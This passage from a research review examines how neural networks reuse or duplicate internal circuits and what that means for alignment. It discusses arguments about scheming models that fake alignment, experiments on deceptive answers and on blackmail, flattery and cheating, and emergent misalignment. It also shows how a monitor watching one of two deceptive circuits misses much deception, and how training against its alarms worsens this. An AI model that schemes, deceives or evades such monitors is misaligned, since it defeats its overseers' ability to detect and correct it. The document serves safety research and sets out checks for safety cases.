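Here *s* is the complexity of the simplest model of people that makes the two functions agree. The honest option is simpler if *s* is larger than *c*(*f*₊). For example, if *f*₊ takes 50 bits and *s* is 60 bits, the honest option is simpler by 10 bits.

The saving depends on both functions using the same *H*. A commenter on the post pointed out that, for any weights the two functions don't share, training would have to arrive at the same function twice for them to agree. This squares the function's probability, so one that takes 20 bits would count as 40, which strengthens the preference for simple functions without favouring honest ones. Hubinger replied that the saving comes from the shared part, and accepted that none of the post's complexity arguments would work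 if the two functions were separate models that couldn't reuse each other's weights.

Shared weights are not enough either. In one version of the proposal, the functions have to agree only on questions that a person should be able to understand. A model of a person who understands nothing passes this test automatically. Describing such a person takes almost no bits, so *s* is close to zero and the honest option loses. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as basically fatal to the approach.

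Current language models give some reason to expect either kind of reporter. They learn from text, so they get a lot of practice at putting what they have worked out into words, and a direct translator could reuse that ability. But they get just as much practice at predicting what people will write, including false statements, and the other kind of reporter could reuse that. If both circuits are already present, reuse doesn't determine which one further training will strengthen.

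If a model has one internal signal for dishonesty, a lie detector trained on some kinds of lie should work on others. *Liars' Bench* (2025) found that detectors failed to generalise in this way, which could mean that different lies use different circuits. Anthropic mentions that the detectors may instead have learned from lies the models hadn't produced themselves and so picked up the wrong features.

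After publishing the ELK report, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better proposals and received 197. One group of proposals would test how easily a reporter can be converted into a system that predicts other human behaviour, and penalise it during training if the conversion is easy. A human simulator should be easy to convert because it already contains a model of people. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter contains the same model in a scrambled form that nothing else can use. Another proposal would compress the predictor's internal state before passing it to the reporter. The Alignment Research Center expected the best compression to rely on something like direct translation in some places and human imitation in others. A reporter that mixed the two could be honest on one subject and not on another, and tests on a few subjects might miss this.

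### Redirecting a single search process

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) bases a safety proposal on Wentworth's case for general-purpose search. The proposal assumes that a trained model has developed a general-purpose search process and an internal concept for a suitable goal, such as what the user intends. Researchers would locate both and point the search at that goal. This would solve the problem of a model learning a different goal from the one its developers intended. People would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence.

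Both the search process and the shortcuts that make it fast would have to work for the new goal as well as the old one. In the comments, Shah doubted that they would. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so its main task is to come up with a few good ones. If the part that comes up with plans is specialised for the old goal, changing the goal might achieve little.

Another commenter cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with many shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. Someone could redirect the search to get as many pawns as possible, but the shortcuts would no longer help, and Stockfish's tables of solved endgames would be useless. The commenter compared the likely loss of ability to the gap between an older machine-learning method and modern deep learning. A third participant replied that a redirected system could work well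 enough despite being inefficient, unless it had to compete with systems that had not been redirected.

Wentworth answered Shah by repeating that good shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal, and used people as an example. One colleague had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and moderated online debates. Such a person must have a planning process that works for many goals, because employers give people new goals all the time.

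Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole system is a search for a single goal, so training strongly favours building shortcuts for that goal. In the other, the system calls on a search process to solve many smaller problems. Another part of that system decides which problem to solve next, so Shah asked what redirecting the search would mean. Wentworth proposed changing only the outermost call, which sets the overall goal, and letting the search continue to set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a model could have this design and saw no strong reason why redirecting it would fail, but still expected real systems to be more specialised.

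*Searching for Goals* tested the idea on a small agent in a simple open-ended environment. The agent had reflexes that depended on its goal. The researchers could redirect these reflexes at least partly, but they found no long-range planning they could redirect. This is only one agent, but it shows that responding to different goals doesn't require a general search process.

A transformer's layers run in order, which creates another difficulty. A model that plans in several rounds without writing anything down needs a separate search circuit for each round. If it has three, redirecting one would leave the other two aimed at the old goal, and the researchers might not know about them. The method would be better suited to a looped model, or to one that writes out its plans.

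### A goal as a copy or a pointer

Reuse also matters in the debate about scheming, which means behaving well during training to pursue a different goal later. Hubinger has argued that a preference for simplicity makes scheming more likely. In this analysis, a model consists of a world model, a planning process and a goal, and only the goal differs between an aligned model and a schemer. An aligned model needs the goal its developers intended, which may be complicated, while training can end up with a very simple goal for a schemer, because any long-term goal that gives it a reason to behave well during training will do.

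Robert Kirk objected that this counts the intended goal twice. A schemer has to know what its developers want in order to pretend to want it, so its world model must already contain a description of the intended goal. An aligned model has the same description, so its goal can be a pointer, meaning a short instruction to pursue whatever that description refers to, instead of a second copy. The schemer also needs a pointer to the description in order to imitate an aligned model, so the two models differ little in complexity.

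Hubinger later persuaded Kirk, however, that the original argument holds if simplicity alone determines what training finds. In that case, the simplest world model might contain little more than the laws of physics, and the model would work out everything else each time it ran. It would then have no stored description of the intended goal for a pointer to refer to. An aligned model would have to encode that goal in full, while a schemer could work it out when needed. Kirk had earlier suggested that an aligned model could point to the result of the same computation, which would again leave the two almost equally complex.

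Current language models store many human concepts. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a second copy of one could need, as part of a discussion of "parameter simplicity", which depends on how many parameters a network uses for an algorithm. Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters to store at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then uses at most a million parameters on average, so even a complete second copy of an average one would take up at most a millionth of the model.

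A pointer would be far smaller. If a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, it could give each one an address of 50 binary digits. At one parameter per digit, a pointer would take 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of the model. Carlsmith also sees no obvious reason why a complicated concept should be harder to point to than a simple one. "Wabi-sabi", the Japanese idea of beauty in imperfect things, may take more parameters to represent than "pleasure", but once a model has both concepts, either may be just as easy to pursue.

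Pointers can still favour scheming if their addresses differ in length. Many goals would lead to scheming, so training can select one with a short address. In Carlsmith's example, the intended goal might be at address 12,634, which takes 14 binary digits, while a goal that leads to scheming has an address between 1 and 100, which takes at most seven. The schemer would then save at least seven parameters. Carlsmith thinks such differences are probably very small. A schemer may also need extra parameters to work out when to behave well and when to stop, which could cancel the saving.

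Weight decay should favour reusing a concept over learning a second copy of it, because the circuit that uses the concept to make predictions and the circuit that uses it as a goal can read the same input. But if the model has to use the concept before the layer that computes it, it might learn a second version, which could differ from the one that researchers find and inspect.

Reuse makes an aligned goal easier to learn, but it also makes one easier to fake. A model can use its stored concept of honesty either to be honest or to imitate honesty while scheming. Finding that concept inside a model therefore doesn't show whether the model is honest.

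### Empathy by default

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge (2023) argues that empathy comes from reuse. The brain learns a detailed model of the world, but its reward signals are simple and cover only situations it has experienced. It therefore has to learn a reward model that estimates how good or bad other situations would be. If the brain represents someone else's pain in much the same way as its own, the reward model will treat both as bad, even though it learned only from the brain's own pain.

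The argument relies on reuse to support its claim that the two representations are similar. Millidge argues that a brain with no overlap between them would need separate versions of every concept for itself and for others, requiring at least twice the storage and twice the data. The theory predicts that empathy should be common among mammals and stronger towards those who resemble us. As evidence, Millidge cites rats that refuse to pull a lever for food when doing so gives another rat an electric shock. An AI system with a learned reward model might develop empathy for people in the same way, but its circumstances are so unlike ours that the overlap could be small.

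In *Against empathy-by-default*, Steven Byrnes accepts that representations of self and other overlap, but argues that this doesn't produce lasting empathy by default. Tofu and feta look alike and people eat both with a fork, but someone who likes tofu won't keep liking feta after finding that it tastes bad. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to watching a friend, Ahmed, eat tofu. Eating tofu himself gives Byrnes a good taste and satisfies his hunger, while watching Ahmed eat it does neither. A reward model that learns from both experiences will soon value only his own eating. Similarly, a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but learning would correct the mistake.

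Whether learning can remove this empathy depends on what the reward model can represent. Suppose eating is worth 1 and pain −1 when they happen to me, and both are worth 0 when they happen to Ahmed. A very simple reward model might add one number for the event to another for the person. It can't fit these four cases, because the number for "me" would have to raise the value of eating and also lower the value of pain. With equal numbers of each case, its best fit is 0.5 for eating and −0.5 for pain, for both of us. Ahmed's eating and pain would then permanently get half the value they are worth when they happen to me. If the reward model can also respond to combinations such as "I am in pain", it can fit all four cases, and the empathy disappears.

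Brains and networks with hidden layers can learn such combinations, which supports Byrnes's view. The world model can still use one concept of pain for everybody, so the storage saving Millidge describes doesn't depend on empathy. Spillover could last longer in situations where the reward model has had no chance to learn the difference, such as those that did not occur in training.

A commenter suggested that empathy could also last if a young animal's welfare depends on the welfare of those around it. Byrnes replied that people don't keep other childhood lessons in this way. As a child, Byrnes could not drive legally or safely, but is not reluctant to drive as an adult. Byrnes does think the shared concepts may be one ingredient of human empathy, along with mechanisms that evolved specifically for it.

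### Emotion concepts in a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, such as happiness or desperation. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They call the resulting direction in the activations an emotion vector.

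Each of these vectors represents an emotion regardless of who has it. The vectors respond to whatever emotion matters at that point in the text, and don't by themselves track what any one character feels, including the Assistant, the character the model plays in conversations. The model can still track this by attending to earlier tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues also identified other kinds of emotion representation, so these results don't show that the model fails to distinguish the Assistant from others.

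The vectors came from stories about other characters, but they also affect the Assistant's behavior. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to rate each activity with the Elo system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points. An increase of that size would raise the activity's chance of being chosen over a previously equal alternative from 50% to about 77%. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by an average of 303 points.

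This supports Millidge's premise that a model can use one concept for itself and for others, but it doesn't show that another's happiness is good for the model in the way its own would be. When users described a death or a break-in, the vectors for sadness or fear became more active just before the Assistant's reply, but so did the vector for "loving", which also became more active when users described good news. The researchers connect this with the Assistant's tendency to give caring replies, which its training encourages. A model can use the same concept of sadness for everybody and still respond to it in whatever way it has learned to.

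Shared emotion concepts can also carry over bad behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors influence how often the model uses blackmail, flatters users or cheats to get a high score. A model that has learned from stories how desperate people behave may reuse that knowledge when the Assistant is in a desperate situation.

### Training a model to treat others like itself

If shared representations don't produce empathy by themselves, developers can try to add more sharing. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, did this with pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an object and has to recommend a room to itself, while in the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to him. The researchers measured the difference between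 the two prompts' activations at one attention layer, then trained a small set of added weights to reduce this difference.

They tested the models on a story about a burglary. The model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and only the model knows which of two rooms it is in. Bob asks where it is. An answer counts as deceptive if it sends Bob to the room with the cheap object. Each result after training is an average over five runs:

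| Model | Deceptive answers before training | With a prompt asking for honesty | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.36% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.71% |

An earlier workshop version of the paper reported a similar drop for Mistral-7B, from 95.2% to 15.9%. The training had little effect on general ability. Mistral-7B's score on a conversation test rose from 7.26 to 7.3, and the scores of the two larger models fell by less than half a point. The models could also still tell Bob's point of view from their own. When they had seen an object in one place and Bob had seen it in another, two of them always correctly reported where Bob thought it was, and the third did so 95.2% of the time. Carauleanu and colleagues also report less deception in small agents they trained to move around a simple simulated space.

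The results don't support the idea that models are empathetic by default, because before training the models deceived Bob in most or all cases. They were partly following instructions, since the story includes an instruction to keep the object from others. But whatever overlap already existed between how they represented themselves and how they represented Bob was not enough to prevent deception.

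The test is also close to the training, since both concern stealing an object and recommending a room. A model asked to recommend a room to itself would name the one with the object, so making its response to Bob more like its response to itself leads directly to the honest answer. The model might have learned only to name the room with the valuable object. To rule this out, researchers could test the model on stories in which the honest answer differs from the one it would give itself.

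Changes to names, wording and motives made only a moderate difference. Across seven such variations, training reduced Mistral-7B's average rate of deceptive answers from 56.7% to 12.4%. Mistral-7B did worse on two new stories, where the rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2% in an escape room and only from 100% to 99.68% in a treasure hunt. The two larger models did much better, and neither gave any deceptive answers in the treasure hunt. Narrow training can sometimes change a model's behaviour far more widely, as in emergent misalignment, but the results for Mistral-7B, the smallest model, show that developers can't rely on this.

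It is also unclear how much of the drop in deceptive answers comes from greater overlap. The average difference between activations for the model and for Bob fell in the MLP blocks of Mistral-7B and CalmeRys. In Gemma it stayed at 0.527, even though deceptive answers fell from 100% to 9.36%. The researchers then looked at Gemma's attention layers, where the difference had fallen from 11 to 7.67. A change is most likely there because the training acts on an attention layer. Even in those layers, more similar activations don't show that the model uses one circuit for itself and for Bob.

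Byrnes's argument suggests a test of whether the effect of the overlap training lasts. Researchers could next train the model on ordinary tasks that reward it for treating its own situation differently from someone else's, but don't reward deception. If the overlap shrinks and the deceptive answers return, the overlap lasts only as long as the training that imposes it. If the overlap shrinks but the deceptive answers stay rare, the model probably learned a rule about what to tell Bob rather than a lasting concern for him.

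## Monitoring, editing and fine-tuning when copies may exist

Developers who monitor, edit or retrain a model usually don't know whether the mechanism they are targeting has copies or serves other abilities too.

### A monitor on one of two copies

Suppose a model has two circuits for composing deceptive answers and uses each half the time. A monitor reads the activations of the first circuit. It catches 95% of the deceptive answers from that circuit and none from the other, so overall it catches 0.5 × 95% = 47.5%. Developers who had tested the monitor only on prompts that use the first circuit would expect it to catch 95% of all deceptive answers.

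Training the model to avoid the monitor's alarms could make the problem worse. At first, the monitor would flag 475 out of 1,000 deceptive answers. If training then cut the first circuit's deceptive answers from 500 to 50 but didn't affect the second circuit, flags would fall by 90%, to about 48. Deceptive answers would fall by only 45%, to 550, and the monitor would catch less than 9% of them.

A monitor that reads activations after both circuits have written their results could catch answers from either one if the circuits write in the same form, but copies don't always do so. In the cloned-language experiments, the two sets of embeddings were arranged in much the same way internally but oriented differently, so a detector trained on one set would probably fail on the other. A monitor that reads the model's text avoids this problem, but it can't catch deception that the text doesn't reveal.

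### Edits that hold for one kind of question

An edit can miss a copy in the same way. Edits to facts rarely carried over between languages with different scripts, and can also fail within English. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) edited false facts into models, then asked for each fact directly and as part of questions with two to four steps. They compared their own editing method with six others. The table below shows it alongside two of these, ROME and CaKE. ROME locates a fact in the model's MLP weights and rewrites it there. CaKE trains the model on extra multi-step questions about the new fact. Zhao and colleagues' method traces the connections that matter for a multi-step question and trains only the parts of the model those connections involve.

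| Method | GPT-2 XL: direct questions | GPT-2 XL: multi-step questions | GPT-J: direct questions | GPT-J: multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% | 52.5% | 23.2% |
| CaKE | 76.7% | 40.5% | 85.3% | 56.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 73.9% | 49.0% | 85.2% | 59.3% |

Multi-step questions are harder even for a perfectly edited model, because they also require other facts. This doesn't fully explain ROME's low scores, since the other two methods in the table did much better on the same questions.

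Zhao and colleagues conclude that ROME changes the stored fact but not the routes by which the model uses it in reasoning. A second copy of the fact in later layers would also explain the result, because an edit to the early copy would leave it unchanged. Transformers can learn such copies for two-step questions. In one example, the researchers found that a two-step question used components that its second step asked alone did not, mostly in the middle and late layers, which is consistent with both explanations. To separate them, researchers could check whether edits fail mainly when the edited fact is the second step, and whether the model then answers with the old fact.

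### When other parts take over

Backup circuits cause a different problem, because a behaviour can survive the removal of the circuit that normally produces it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a minimal example, in which two attention heads produce signals *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1, and the output is

1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*).

If both signals are 1, removing either head alone leaves the output at 1, while removing both reduces it to 0. A search that removes one head at a time could therefore miss both. None of the three search methods in the paper identified both heads. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that standard methods often find only some of these alternative routes.

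Language models can also compensate for damage through changes in what their later layers do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

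Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how backup heads compensate for removed ones in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification. When they removed the three main heads that copy the right name, that name's original lead of 2.57 over the wrong name changed by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component while the main heads are working.

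Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each remaining head, first in the intact model and then with the main heads already removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, no better than chance. The backups therefore seem to respond to the loss of particular heads. The method requires researchers to know the main heads already.

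Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair usually involves no backup switching on. They studied how models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the strength of this signal, *λ*, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of most later parts followed a straight line,

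*E* = *own* + *γλ*,

where *own* is what the part contributes without the signal and *γ* is how strongly it responds to the signal. If *γ* is negative, the part is a counterweight, which always opposes the signal. Of 81 parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

For example, if a neuron adds 1 to an answer's score and a counterweight with *own* = 0 and *γ* = −0.6 subtracts 0.6, the score is 0.4. Removing the neuron also stops the counterweight from subtracting, so the score falls by 0.4 instead of 1. The score is now zero because nothing has replaced the neuron's contribution, even though the smaller drop looks like partial repair. If a backup had taken over, the behaviour would have continued.

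Removing a component once can't always distinguish a backup from a counterweight. Gong and colleagues found that the model did much worse when they removed the main heads and held the responding heads at their normal outputs. But this would also happen if the responding heads were counterweights, because they would continue to oppose the answer. Weakening the signal gradually is more informative, because a counterweight responds in proportion, while the response of a backup that switches on would stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the response at three signal strengths and predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of its range.

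*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time increased the contribution of backup heads, while the heads that suppress copying almost stopped doing so. Rescaling can also look like repair, because a model adjusts its activations to a standard size before using them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only this rescaling could have compensated for the head's removal.

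### Side effects on a shared part

When tasks share components, an intervention aimed at one task can also affect others. Removing a task's own components reduced performance on that task hardly more than removing another task's components did, so Li and Subramani infer that methods for editing facts may affect other behaviours if many tasks use the same weight matrices. Neurons are more specific targets, but the neurons used vary so much between examples that an edit based on a few examples may miss those that other examples use. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. These features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

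However, an edit is a much smaller change than removing a whole block. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, ROME, which rewrites MLP weights, changed scores on general knowledge and common sense by only 0.06% and 0.41%. An edit can therefore change a block that every task needs without noticeably harming performance on those tasks, although such broad tests may miss damage to closely related facts.

Single weights can be more precise targets. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that helped a model write harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 out of 8 billion, greatly reduced its ability to comply with harmful requests. Removing weights found using only malware requests also reduced hate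 speech and instructions for physical harm, so these abilities share some weights.

General abilities largely survived, partly because the method avoids weights that ordinary tasks need. That doesn't fully explain the result, since the same method could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities. The models also followed instructions less well and refused harmless questions about finance more often. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the lost ability, which suggests that much of the underlying knowledge remained. Developers who want a model to unlearn something therefore need to check how easily it can relearn it.

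### Narrow training with broad effects

The most striking case of apparent sharing is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) also links the effect to narrow unlearning.

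A model could instead learn to give bad advice only about, say, finance. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared such narrow solutions with general ones and, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), found the general solution much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. One possible reason is that the narrow solution needs both the bad behaviour and a gate that restricts it to finance. If the training data contain only questions about finance, the gate doesn't reduce the error, so training doesn't push the model to learn it.

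Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice using many learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. In tests with 200 or more questions, the largest such advantage was about four points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that changing the schedule is not enough to reach a narrow solution, at least with this dataset.

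The effect also varies by question, with harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99 in one comparison. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20–50% of the variation between questions from the model's activations before the narrow training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that answers tended to be more harmful the closer a question's activations were to those of the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

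Some of the effect may not come from a bad disposition. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on highly upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and these caused some broad misalignment, though less than heavily downvoted answers did. Any further training may partly overwrite a model's earlier safety training. The length of the training answers can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove misalignment permanently, but once the researchers had evened out the answer lengths, they could make the model misaligned again and repeat the cycle.

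The evidence from models' activations is mixed. Li and colleagues computed the direction in which a model's activations differ between misaligned and aligned answers. In one OLMo model, the directions after training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. A monitor based on one direction could therefore miss misalignment that came from different training data.

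Orgad and colleagues provide the best evidence of shared weights. They removed a small set of weights before narrow training, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour but became less misaligned elsewhere. Removing weights identified from one subject usually reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. But the three subjects were medical, financial and sports advice. Li and colleagues found that these datasets have similar effects, which differ from those of insecure code. The result is stronger evidence that similar kinds of advice share weights than that all misalignment has a single mechanism.

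Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change something that many behaviours depend on. This could be a single circuit that they all use, or a feature such as "give harmful advice" that many separate circuits take as input. In the second case, the model reuses the feature but may still have many copies of the computation that acts on it.

### Building on a verified circuit

Reuse can also help, because researchers might verify a circuit once and rely on it in many tasks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that general circuits can justify broader trust, and cites a model that uses the same addition circuit for numbers, months and days. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8 and adds 6. But checking the addition wouldn't be enough to trust the answer, since the model also has to turn 14 into February.

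Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained a small transformer to add with an accuracy above 99.999% and worked out how it handles carries. They then copied its weights into a larger, untrained transformer and trained the larger model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most models built this way quickly became accurate at both.

The researchers counted nodes, each an attention head or MLP block at one position in the text. One model used 96 nodes, 48 of which came from the addition model. It used 42 of these for addition, 40 for subtraction with a positive answer and 29 for subtraction with a negative answer. Many nodes that had added two digits also learned to subtract them. Models trained on both operations from scratch also used the same nodes for both, so this kind of sharing did not require copying the circuit.

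Training changed the inserted circuit after the researchers had verified it. When they restored its original weights every 100 training steps, accuracy fell, so the model's use of the circuit depended on those changes. A proof that the original circuit added correctly would therefore not cover the changed one. Tasks can also share nodes without sharing the whole computation. One model represented borrowing in nearly the same direction for both kinds of subtraction (a similarity of about 0.9), but represented carrying in addition in a very different direction (about 0.21).

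Redundancy also left gaps in the researchers' map of the circuit. When they kept only the mapped nodes in a six-digit model, the model retained about half of its accuracy on subtraction with positive answers and 37% on subtraction with negative ones. Restoring about ten more nodes brought both to at least 94%. The original search had missed these nodes because removing any one of them had little effect.

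### Checks for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If it relies on a monitor, an edit or a verified circuit, it should include the following checks:

- State which tasks, languages and formats the claim covers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes three tests within such limits: whether the circuit makes the same decisions as a known program, whether each of its connections is necessary, and whether irrelevant changes to the input leave its decisions unchanged.
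- Report a monitor's detection rate separately for each kind of input. If a second circuit handles 1% of cases, developers need 299 random cases for a 95% chance of including even one, and random sampling can't reveal a circuit that only unfamiliar inputs activate.
- Remove the main circuit, search again for parts that have become important, and remove those too. Weakening the main circuit gradually can help to distinguish backups from counterweights.
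- Test each edit with new wordings, in other languages, and in questions that use the fact as a first step and as a second step. Then train the model briefly on related material to see whether the old behaviour returns.
- Measure side effects on closely related tasks as well as on general tests, and compare them with the effects of an equally large random change.
- After narrow training, test behaviour on questions both close to the training data and far from it, including questions in other formats.
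- Repeat the checks after any further training, even if the developers inserted a verified circuit and the model still gives the right answers.
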